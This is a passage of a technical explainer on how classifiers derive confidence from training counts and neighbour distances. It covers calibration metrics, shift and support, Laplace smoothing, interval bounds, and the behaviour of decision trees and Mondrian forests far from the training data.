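# Confidence from training counts and nearest neighbours: when it holds outside the training distribution and when it fails

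## What confidence, calibration and shift mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers fit it to training examples whose classes they already know. For each new input, it returns a class and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people use to decide whether to accept the answer, check it by hand or discard it. One way to compute confidence is to count the training examples in the same region as the new input, or to measure the distance to the closest ones. These methods are meant to give lower confidence where training data are sparse.

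Ordinary neural networks often lack that property. The Packt textbook section *8.2 Detecting out-of-distribution data* describes a network for telling cats from dogs that labelled a picture of a parachute "dog" with more than 99% confidence. Such a network typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns its final scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. With only two classes, the least confident output it can give for a parachute is 50% "cat" and 50% "dog".

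*Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) describes a neural network's confident errors in a setting where every correct answer is known. The setting is Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves. Of the 5.43 trillion possible programs nine instructions long, 36,171 can replicate. Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network on replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators, and it erred on only 2 of 7,236 test programs. They then took a starting program, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the program replicates. Within 150 trials, the mean confidence over 1,560 runs reached 100%, and every one of these high-confidence programs was a false positive.

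The experiment shows that fully confident errors exist and are easy to find by searching, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur by chance. Before any search, the network gave random programs a mean confidence of practically zero, so it handled ordinary non-replicators well. Most of the final programs were also only three or four instructions away from a true replicator, so they resemble replicators much more than a parachute resembles a dog.

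### Calibration

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(right | confidence = c) = c for every value c that the model outputs. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single right or wrong answer can't refute a confidence of 80%. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes overconfidence, where confidence exceeds accuracy, from underconfidence, where confidence is below accuracy, and considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

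To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80%. It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one.

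If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 74%. The ECE falls to 0.04 because the two errors partly cancel, although no answer has changed. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this dependence on binning a major limitation of the ECE, because it can sway the result and makes the measure sensitive to small test sets. They point to the Brier score as an alternative that needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes.

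A low ECE is also easy to get. The model in the example gets 74% of its answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 74%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the ways to cheat at calibration. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that real data usually supply one observed label per input, so comparing confidence with frequency checks averages over groups, not the probability for each input. They therefore built simulated cases for which they can compute the exact probability of every outcome.

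### Ranking

Ranking means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones, which the constant 74% fails to do. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. In the example, 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them and ties in 940, so the AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or 0.59.

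This calculation depends only on the order of the scores. The table keeps the same 100 answers and changes only the model's stated confidence for the group of 60 and the group of 40.

| Stated confidence (60 answers / 40 answers) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 99% / 95% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 80% / 65% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 74% / 74% | 0 | 0.50 |

Restating 90% as 80% and 60% as 65% removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. But this requires labelled answers from the distribution where the model will be used, which are often missing when conditions change.

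Many studies of unfamiliar inputs measure only ranking. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training one, and OOD detection is the task of separating such inputs from familiar ones. According to Valdenegro-Toro, AUROC is the most common metric for this task. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, uses it to judge how well uncertainty scores separate the two kinds of input. Here AUROC compares pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, and it does not depend on whether the classifier answered correctly. If a classifier trained on dogs gave 98% confidence to every dog and 97% to every parachute, its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

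Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, define failure prediction as ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones, and all their measures assess that ranking. They call their score "percentile-calibrated", meaning that they convert each raw score into its rank among correctly classified validation examples so that they can combine two scores on different scales. The combined score is not a probability of being right, and they use it only to rank predictions.

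Roschewitz and colleagues report that for a long time most researchers tested calibration methods on data from the same distribution as the data used to tune them, and that most later studies of shift relied on artificially corrupted images.

### Shift and support

"Outside the training distribution" covers several situations, and a confidence must meet different requirements in each. Suppose a model uses age and symptoms to estimate whether a patient has influenza. Its training records come from a clinic that admits only people aged 20 to 70, most of them under 40.

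A model faces covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. This happens if the model moves to a clinic where most patients are in their sixties, and influenza is as likely as before at any given age and set of symptoms. These patients are still within the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the part of input space to which the distribution gives some probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support as the set of points for which every open region containing the point, however small, has positive probability.

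The calibrated answer for a patient of 65 is then still the frequency of influenza among such patients, and the training data provide a little evidence about it. A model that had this frequency right for every kind of patient would stay calibrated however the mix of patients changed, but a model that is right only on average may not. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for a group in which half the cases are easy and half are hard, and it gets 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones right. If the hard cases grow to 90% of the group, accuracy falls to 68% while the stated confidence stays at 80%.

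Children lie outside the training support. Probability theory determines conditional probabilities only where the conditioning distribution has mass, so Chen and Xia show that the training label rule is arbitrary outside the training support and that no sample from the training distribution can estimate it there. Earlier bounds on error under shift include the average difference between the training rule and the test rule, a term that can take any value when the supports don't match. Their replacement uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. It pairs test inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and compares the labels within each pair. Methods that read confidence from neighbours also rely on distance, and they need the further assumption that inputs close together have similar labels.

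An input outside the support of the training distribution may still have a valid label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons, which it describes as covariate shift. The classifier's confidence on the cartoons is calibrated if it matches the share of them it labels correctly. If that share is 90%, a confidence of 50% is underconfident and therefore miscalibrated. Low confidence far from the training data is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee calibration.

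In practice, we also cannot tell where the support ends. A sample of ten thousand will usually contain no points from a region with probability one in a million, just as it contains none from a region with probability zero.

A label-rule change alters how likely each label is for a given input, while the inputs themselves stay the same. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, which would ordinarily cause little worry but pointed to a coronavirus infection during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibrated confidence has to match the new frequency of infection, but nothing in the patient's record shows that the frequency has changed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify when true labels are unavailable after deployment.

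Authors use different names for these shifts. Valdenegro-Toro calls the cough example label shift, and counts the arrival of new classes as a form of covariate shift. *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) reserves "label shift" for a change in how common each class is while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and uses "concept drift" for changes in the conditional relations. A change in class frequencies generally changes the label rule too. Suppose 90% of influenza patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. If influenza rises from 10% to 50% of all patients, the chance that a patient with a fever has influenza rises from 33% to 82%.

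### Inputs with no valid label

The parachute doesn't fit any of these cases well, since neither "cat" nor "dog" is right. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes such inputs, from classes unseen in training, as having labels outside the training label set. Under the literal definition of calibration, confidence on these inputs should be zero, because no answer the model can give is right. But a softmax always gives its top answer at least 50% with two classes and at least 10% with ten, so we need a convention for what "calibrated" means here.

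One convention is to aim for low confidence on OOD inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the widespread practice of training the model to give low confidence on substitute OOD samples, such as noise or images from unrelated datasets. Another convention is to add a class for OOD inputs. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adds a "garbage class" to the k existing classes and trains it on irrelevant X-ray images that resemble the relevant ones in structure. With language models, the extra option can be included in the prompt. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) prompts the model to answer "unknown" when an image belongs to none of the listed classes.

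Adding an extra class or an "unknown" option restores the ordinary meaning of calibration, because "unknown" can now be the right answer. One can then check whether 80% of the inputs called unknown with 80% confidence really are unknown. The low-confidence convention doesn't allow this check, because it only requires confidence to be low, without specifying how low.

### Missing knowledge and noisy labels

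A model may report 67% confidence because two of the three similar cases it has seen were positive, or because two thousand of three thousand were. With only three cases, the true frequency could be almost anything. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Three thousand cases establish the frequency well, and the remaining uncertainty comes from label noise, where inputs the model can't distinguish have different labels because of chance, faulty measurement or disagreement among the people who assigned them.

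In the simulations of Dai and colleagues, the amount of label noise is known exactly. One memo describes a fictional paper submission whose probability of acceptance, given everything in the memo, is 0.860. The best prediction from the memo is acceptance, which is wrong 14% of the time. They call the best possible predictor's error rate, averaged over all inputs, the Bayes error. It is irreducible only relative to the available information. More examples of the same kind would not change it, but a new measurement on each case could lower it. The simulations raise it from low to high by hiding more of the attributes that decide the outcome.

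Telling the two apart from data is harder than defining them. cleverhans' *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019), an explainer on neighbour-based confidence, considers an input whose supporting training points belong to several classes, attributes the ambiguity to limited data and calls it epistemic. That may be the cause, but if the labels around that input are truly mixed, more data will only add more mixed neighbours. Valdenegro-Toro observes that an estimate of label noise has no basis beyond the training support, because the model learned the noise from data and there are none there.

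### Three sources of confidence

Methods based on cell counts divide the input space into cells, such as the leaves of a decision tree, and count the training examples of each class in the cell that contains the new input. The confidence is the share of the most common class in that cell, usually after a correction for small counts.

Neighbour methods measure the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training example, without using fixed boundaries. The distance can be measured between raw inputs or in feature space, the space of internal vectors that a trained network computes. For example, *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) filters out predictions for images in sparse parts of feature space.

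Uncertainty from learned parameters comes from the fitted weights or the outputs, so it needs no stored examples at the time of use. It can take the form of the largest softmax probability, disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks, or a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the weights. The 99% confidence for the parachute was of this kind. In networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, such confidence can even rise as an input moves away from the training data.

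## How a count becomes a confidence

Suppose one cell of the influenza model covers patients in their thirties with a fever and a cough, and 19 of the 20 training patients in that cell had influenza. Dividing 19 by 20 gives a confidence of 95% for the next such patient. The same rule gives 100% after a single positive case and is undefined for a cell without examples. The usual correction, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats the true rate of influenza in the cell as an unknown number and assigns probabilities to its possible values.

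### The rule for two classes

Call the true rate p. Laplace's rule starts from a prior, a distribution that describes p before any examples arrive, and makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. This uniform distribution belongs to the Beta family, where its name is Beta(1, 1). If s of the n examples in the cell are positive, the probability of those labels for a given p is p^s (1 − p)^(n − s). Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a new distribution for p, Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). The confidence that the next example is positive is the mean of that distribution:

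∫ p^(s + 1) (1 − p)^(n − s) dp / ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1 and can be evaluated with ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, after which most factors cancel. The result is the frequency you would get after adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative example to the cell. Statisticians call this Laplace smoothing.

| Positives / examples | Plain frequency | Smoothed confidence | Central 95% of the distribution of p |
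|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 / 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 19 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 1,900 / 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Smoothing lowers the estimate from 20 examples by four percentage points but barely changes the estimate from 2,000. An empty cell and an evenly split one both give 0.5, so we need n or the width of the distribution to tell them apart.

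### Several classes and empty cells

With K classes, the unknown is a list of K rates that add up to 1, and the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. If all such lists are equally likely at the start, and s_k of the n examples belong to class k, the confidence in class k is (s_k + 1) / (n + K).

Adding one imaginary example per class is a mild correction with two classes, but it becomes severe as the number of classes grows. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a class with 19 of the 20 examples in a cell would get a confidence of 20/1,020, or 2%. Developers can use a smaller number α of imaginary examples per class, which makes the confidence (s_k + α) / (n + Kα). With α = 0.001, the imaginary examples add up to one and the confidence is 90%.

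When a cell contains no training examples, the confidence comes from the prior alone. The formula gives each of the K classes 1/K for any positive α, so the result depends on how the developers defined the classes. In an empty cell, "cat" gets 50% if the only alternative is "dog", but 10% if nine dog breeds replace "dog".

A prior can also reflect how common each class is. If 10% of the clinic's patients have influenza, a prior with a mean of 0.1 gives 90% confidence in "no influenza" for a cell with no training examples. This confidence is calibrated if patients who land in empty cells have influenza at the general rate, which developers can check on patients they held out of training. To flag missing data, they also need to look at n. The same formulas also work with pseudo-counts, including those that some networks learn to output.

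### How far a frequency can be off

The ranges for p in the table depend on the prior. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that doesn't. It applies to n independent labels that are each positive with probability p, and it limits the probability that the frequency s/n misses p by ε or more to 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this limit equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

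|s/n − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/100), or 0.19. If 40 of the 50 examples are positive, p could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99. With 2,000 examples the margin falls to 0.03, and halving the margin always takes four times as many examples. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) start from this type of bound for a network's error rate in one region of its input space. They point out that the bound is infinite when the region has no examples.

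Hoeffding's margin is equally wide for frequencies of 50% and 95%, although frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. This interval excludes a value of p if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below δ/2. For a count of 19 out of 20 and δ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.75 to 0.999, while Hoeffding's runs from 0.65 to 1.

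The standard textbook formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable for small counts. It extends 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n) on either side of the frequency f observed in n examples, so its width is zero when 20 of 20 examples are positive. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated samples with known true rates. For high rates and samples below 50, the nominal 95% interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% or less. Adding two imaginary positives and two imaginary negatives before computing the interval raised that share to about 95% or more.

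Each of these margins applies to a single cell chosen before looking at the data. If a model has 1,000 cells and each margin fails 5% of the time, 50 will be wrong on average. Park and colleagues divide δ by the number of cells so that all the intervals hold at once with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 cells of 50 examples each, this raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.19 to 0.33.

### Why the cells should come before the labels

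Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the developers fixed the cells before seeing the labels. The examples in a cell are then a random sample of the inputs that fall there, and each is positive with probability p, the cell's true rate. A new input from the same distribution that falls in the cell is also positive with probability p, so the cell's frequency is right on average over possible training sets, and its error shrinks as n grows.

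Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a model with finitely many fixed cells is approximately calibrated whatever the distribution, with a guaranteed error that depends mainly on the smallest cell count. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible for recalibration methods that always turn different scores into different confidences, such as temperature scaling, which divides a network's final scores by a single fitted number. A finite set of cells avoids this problem because many inputs share one confidence, and their labels can be pooled to check it.

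When counts are small, Laplace's rule can be far off if its prior doesn't match the true rates. Suppose every label is a coin flip, and each of 1,000 fixed cells holds ten examples. About one cell will contain ten positives by chance. Laplace's rule gives it a confidence of 11/12, or 92%, although its true rate is 50%, like every other cell's. The rule would be right on average for cells with ten positives out of ten if true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as its uniform prior assumes.

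Using the labels to shape the cells can make every cell overconfident. With the same coin-flip labels, someone could draw the boundaries so that each cell contains 20 examples, all of one class. Every cell would then give a confidence of 21/22, or 95%, and half of the new answers would be wrong. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. They train a scoring model on one part, use a second part to set boundaries that give each cell roughly the same number of examples, and calculate the frequencies using only the remaining part.

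### The average over a cell and the rate at an input

Even a perfect estimate of p describes only the average over the cell. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group a cancer risk of 60%. It could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do. The 60% would then be correct for the group but wrong by 40 percentage points for every person in it.

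Counts can't rule this out unless we assume something about how the rate varies between inputs. With continuous measurements, no two inputs are exactly alike, so we see at most one label for each. Suppose every label is a coin flip in one world. In another, each input has a fixed label, but the labels alternate in a very fine, irregular pattern. Samples from the two worlds look the same, yet the rate at an input is 0.5 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second, so an interval that is valid in both can't be narrow. Gupta and colleagues build on a theorem by Barber, which shows that if an interval for the rate at individual inputs must be valid for every distribution, its width can't shrink to zero, however many examples there are.

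Writing q(x) for the true rate at input x, we can split the error of the cell's frequency into two parts:

s/n − q(x) = (s/n − p) + (p − q(x))

The difference s/n − p is sampling error, which comes from having only n examples. The difference p − q(x) comes from variation of the true rate inside the cell. If we square the total error and average it over possible training sets and over new inputs in the cell, the cross term vanishes, because p is the average of q(x):

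mean squared error = p(1 − p)/n + variance of q(x) within the cell

For the cancer group, this is 0.24/n + 0.16. Increasing the number of examples from 20 to 2,000 removes 99% of the sampling error but reduces the total only from 0.172 to 0.160. The formula also assumes that new inputs are distributed within the cell in the same way as the training inputs.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation in true rates among inputs with the same confidence the "grouping loss", and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) makes the same split for the cells of a partition. This variation adds to the Brier score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) considers a model that always gives 50% when the true rate is 90% for some inputs and 10% for others. If the two groups are the same size, the model's Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from variation between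 inputs and 0.09 from label noise.

Developers can detect part of the variation by subdividing a group and comparing the frequencies in its parts. If a group with a rate of 70% splits into equal halves with rates of 60% and 80%, the variance of the true rate within the group is at least 0.01. This comparison misses any variation inside the halves. Frequencies in small parts also differ by chance even when the true rate is constant, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of that chance difference. With this method they found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

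### Large cells, small cells and the reference class problem

Smaller cells usually contain less variation but also fewer examples. Suppose the input is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rate at x equals x. The table divides 1,000 examples equally among cells of equal width. "Typical error" here means the square root of the mean squared error.

| Cells | Examples per cell | Squared sampling error | Variance within cells | Typical error |
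|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.08333 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00168 | 0.00083 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01667 | 0.00001 | 0.13 |

The single large cell has the highest count and the largest error. In this example, the best number of cells is about the cube root of the number of examples. With a million examples, the best number would be 100 and the typical error would fall to 0.005, so a thousand times as much data makes the error ten times smaller.

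Each added measurement multiplies the number of cells, so the cells soon outnumber the examples. Ten measurements with ten bands each make ten billion cells, and a million examples leave at least 99.99% of them empty. Ji and colleagues must also choose how finely to partition a neural network. Treating the whole network as one region gives every input the same error bound, but in the finest partition, most test inputs fall in regions without training examples.

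Philosophers call the choice of cell the reference class problem. To estimate the probability of a single event from frequencies, we have to place it in a class of similar events, and different classes give different frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, connect it to machine learning with the example of an insurer estimating the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. Nobody in the records is identical to Alice, so the most specific class is empty. The insurer can group her with people of similar age, weight or medical history, but each grouping may give a different death rate.

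Roth and Tolbert also discuss a rodeo with 1,000 attendees, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The estimated chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with all attendees, 10% if we class him with the Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. The largest class is also the least specific, so the highest count is a poor guide to which class to use. In this version the totals show that Alfred paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians can fit among ten payers only if he is one of them. Usually the counts for two overlapping classes don't determine the rate in the overlap.

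A partition puts each input in exactly one cell, which determines which count to use but doesn't justify using it. Another partition might give the same patient a different confidence from an equally large count. Roth and Tolbert argue that this is less of a problem when models make many predictions. If one model gives a large group of patients 30% and another gives the same group 70%, the group's observed frequency can't match both. The disagreement therefore identifies a group whose data can show that at least one model is wrong. Developers can then correct that model, but they can't run the same test on Alice alone.

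### Duplicates and grouped examples

The formulas so far require n independent examples, but records often come in groups, such as several visits by one patient, frames from one video or copies of one image. Because these examples resemble each other, they tend to fall in the same cell and can raise its count without adding much evidence. For groups of m examples each, statisticians estimate how many independent examples would give an equally precise frequency:

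effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the labels that comes from differences between groups. The effective size is n when ρ is 0, and it falls to the number of groups when ρ is 1, as when each group contains exact copies of one example. For 1,000 examples in groups of 100 with ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 1,000/50.5, or about 20.

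If 950 of those 1,000 examples are positive, Laplace's rule gives 0.949 and Hoeffding's margin is 0.04. Scaling the counts down to the effective size lowers the estimate to 0.909 and widens the margin to about 0.30. This margin is approximate because the effective size matches only the variance of the frequency. Collecting more examples from the same ten groups would hardly help, since the effective size can't exceed 10/0.5, or 20.

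Losses of this kind occur in real data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) analyses 2,400 language-model answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts is 0.258, so the answers give as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the standard error, the typical sampling error of an average score, with and without a correction for groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so grouping doesn't always reduce precision much.

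The correction is less reliable when there are few groups. Anglin simulated a classifier applied to about 30 texts from each of 20 people. The correlation between results for the same person's texts was about 0.1, so the 600 texts carried about as much information as 154 independent ones. Intervals based on this effective size contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and adjusting for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

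Whether to count people or texts also depends on where the model will be used. Anglin notes that if it will only process texts from the people in the dataset, learning their habits isn't necessarily a fault. If it will process texts from new people, each person's texts should all go in either the training data or the test data, and the intervals should reflect the number of people in the sample.

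## Counting in the leaves of decision trees and forests

A decision tree computes its confidence directly from cell counts. To build the tree, a program tries thresholds on each measurement, such as "temperature above 38 °C", and splits the training examples at the threshold that best separates the classes. It then splits each part in the same way, stopping when a part contains only one class or too few examples to split again. These final parts, called leaves, are the tree's cells. The thresholds assign each new input to one leaf.

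A random forest averages the confidences of many trees. The training algorithm fits each tree to a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training examples, and usually considers only a random subset of the measurements at each split. This randomness gives the trees different leaves, so their average confidence changes more gradually across inputs than a single tree's does.

### Leaves without an outer wall

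Suppose a tree uses a single measurement x, the training values run from 0 to 1, and the last leaf is "x above 0.5". The leaf holds 200 training examples, 198 of them positive, so Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a positive as 199/202, or 98.5%. This is a good estimate for new inputs from the training distribution, if we ignore for now that the labels helped to choose the threshold. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the leaf's rate is 96.4% to 99.9%.

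The leaf has no upper limit, so the tree gives 98.5% at both x = 0.6 and x = 1,000. Many training examples lie near 0.6, but the one nearest to 1,000 is 999 units away. The interval is equally wide at both points because n is 200 for both.

With more measurements, almost every leaf is open on some side. To enclose a leaf, the path to it needs a lower and an upper threshold on every measurement, which takes at least 40 splits for 20 measurements. A tree ten splits deep can't have any closed leaves if it uses more than five measurements. In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022) attribute forests' overconfidence far from the data to these open regions, and replace the constant confidence in each region with a Gaussian kernel, which fades with distance.

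Averaging many trees doesn't help, because the program places every threshold between training values. One tree may have its last threshold at 0.48 and another at 0.53, but every x above 1 is beyond all of them, so the forest's confidence at 1,000 is the same as at 1. People often use disagreement between the trees as a warning sign, but it also stays constant beyond the edge of the data, so trees that agree at the edge agree everywhere beyond it.

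Recalibrating the forest on held-out data from the training distribution has the same limitation. Such methods replace each score with a corrected one, so two inputs with the same original score get the same corrected score. Dey and colleagues tested two of these methods on 45 tabular datasets, using points up to five times as far from the origin as the farthest training example. They took the frequency of the most common class as the right confidence far from the training data, and reported that both methods failed completely by this measure.

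### Splits that make frequencies too extreme

Leaf frequencies can also be wrong in the middle of the data, because a tree uses the labels to choose its splits. If every label is a coin flip and a tree splits on one measurement until each leaf contains a single class, every unbroken run of equal labels becomes a leaf. Laplace's rule then gives a confidence of 67% for a run of one example and 92% for a run of ten. The average confidence over new inputs is 77%, but only half of the predictions are right.

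*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) credits Zadrozny and Elkan with identifying both this pull towards 0 and 1 and the unstable frequencies that result when repeated splitting puts few examples in each leaf. Their remedy was to prune leaves with too few examples. Averaging many trees also moderates the extremes, since different trees separate the same labels in different ways. But *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that forests give more extreme predictions when the program considers more measurements at each split.

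*Random Forest Calibration* cites two studies in which calibrating each tree separately before averaging made the forest's final calibration worse, sometimes worse than with no calibration at all. A likely reason is that when calibrated trees disagree, their average is too close to the middle.

A tree's boundaries also depend on the training labels, and the count in a leaf doesn't measure how much those boundaries would move if the labels were different. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, measured this effect on three credit and marketing datasets. He fitted a logistic regression to obtain a probability for each person, drew 200 new sets of labels from those probabilities, and trained a tree on each set. If the leaf is fixed, a person's predicted probability varies only through sampling error in the leaf's label frequency, with variance p(1 − p)/n.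 Changes in the tree itself produced 7 to 15 times as much variance.

On the Taiwanese credit data, these variances correspond to typical errors of about 1 percentage point from the leaf and 4 from the tree. On the home loan data, the errors are about 4 and 10 points. The ratios may be somewhat too high, because Cavus's procedure for estimating the second part compares the complete predictions of retrained trees, which also contain sampling error from the leaves. The study covers single trees, for which an error margin computed from n alone is far too narrow. A forest averages away much of the variation between trees.

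### Choosing splits on one half and counting on the other

The remedy for extreme frequencies is to split the data, as Gupta and colleagues do when they set their cell boundaries. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) does this with "double-sample" trees. For each tree, the program draws a random subsample and divides it in half. It uses the labels in one half to choose the splits and those in the other to compute the leaf values. Statisticians call such trees honest. Each tree uses only half of its examples for counting, but the program draws a new division for every tree, so each example helps choose splits in some trees and compute leaf values in others.

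In the coin-flip example, the expected frequency in every honest leaf is 50%. The observed frequency in small leaves can still differ from 50% by chance, and some of these leaves may receive no examples from the counting half.

More data is no substitute for this separation. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) gives an example with a million training examples in which the best prediction is the same everywhere, yet a forest of ordinary trees still predicted systematically higher values near the edges of the input space than in the middle. The paper describes this bias as too subtle to matter in most applications. Honest trees can also do worse in practice, because they have fewer examples for each task. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) notes that honesty can improve or worsen predictions.

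In an honest tree, the frequency in a leaf is a fair estimate of the average rate across that leaf, but the rate at a particular input may differ. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves that honest trees converge to the true value at a point if the leaf around it shrinks to zero size while the number of examples grows fast enough to keep the leaf filled. A leaf with no outer boundary never shrinks around a distant point, so the proof doesn't apply there. For example, if the half of the data used for counting puts 99 positives and one negative in the leaf "x above 0.5", an honest tree with add-one smoothing gives 100/102, or 98%, at both x = 0.6 and x = 1,000.

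### Mondrian trees

Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014), in *Mondrian Forests*, describe a kind of tree whose cells end where their data end. The name comes from the Mondrian process, a random way of dividing a space into boxes that resembles the painter's compositions. The program builds each tree as follows:

1. It draws the smallest box that contains all the training examples.
2. It draws a random waiting time until the box splits. The average waiting time is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths, so large boxes tend to split sooner.
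3. It picks a measurement at random, with longer sides more likely, and a random threshold along that side. The labels play no part in this choice.
4. It draws a new smallest box around the examples on each side of the threshold and repeats the procedure, adding up the waiting times, until a fixed time limit.

Each split applies only inside its box. When a new input arrives, the program follows it down from the first box. If the input lies outside a box, it may branch off there into a new leaf of its own, with probability

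1 − exp(−Δη)

Here η is the distance by which the input lies outside the box, summed over all measurements, and Δ is the time from the split that created the box to the box's own split, or to the time limit if it never splits. An input inside the box has η = 0 and can't branch off. The tree averages over all the places where the input could branch off, weighting each by its probability.

A new leaf contains no labels, so its prediction comes from the boxes above it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a hierarchical prior, which assumes that the class frequencies in a box resemble those in the larger box around it. For the largest box, the prior is a uniform distribution that gives each of K classes probability 1/K. An input very far from the training data almost certainly branches off at the largest box, and its prediction approaches this uniform distribution.

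For a small calculation, take a single tree with training values between 0 and 1. The first box splits at time 1, at x = 0.5, and the limit is time 3. The upper box runs from 0.5 to 1 and contains 198 positives and 2 negatives, and the lower box contains 2 positives and 198 negatives. An input above 1 lies outside the first box by x − 1 and outside the upper box by the same amount. The probability that it never branches off is

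exp(−1 × (x − 1)) × exp(−2 × (x − 1)) = exp(−3(x − 1))

If it stays, the prediction is 99%. If it branches off, the prediction is 50%, because the smoothing rule passes upwards only whether each class occurs in a box, and both classes occur in both boxes.

| x | Ordinary tree | Probability of branching off | Mondrian tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.5% | 0 | 99% |
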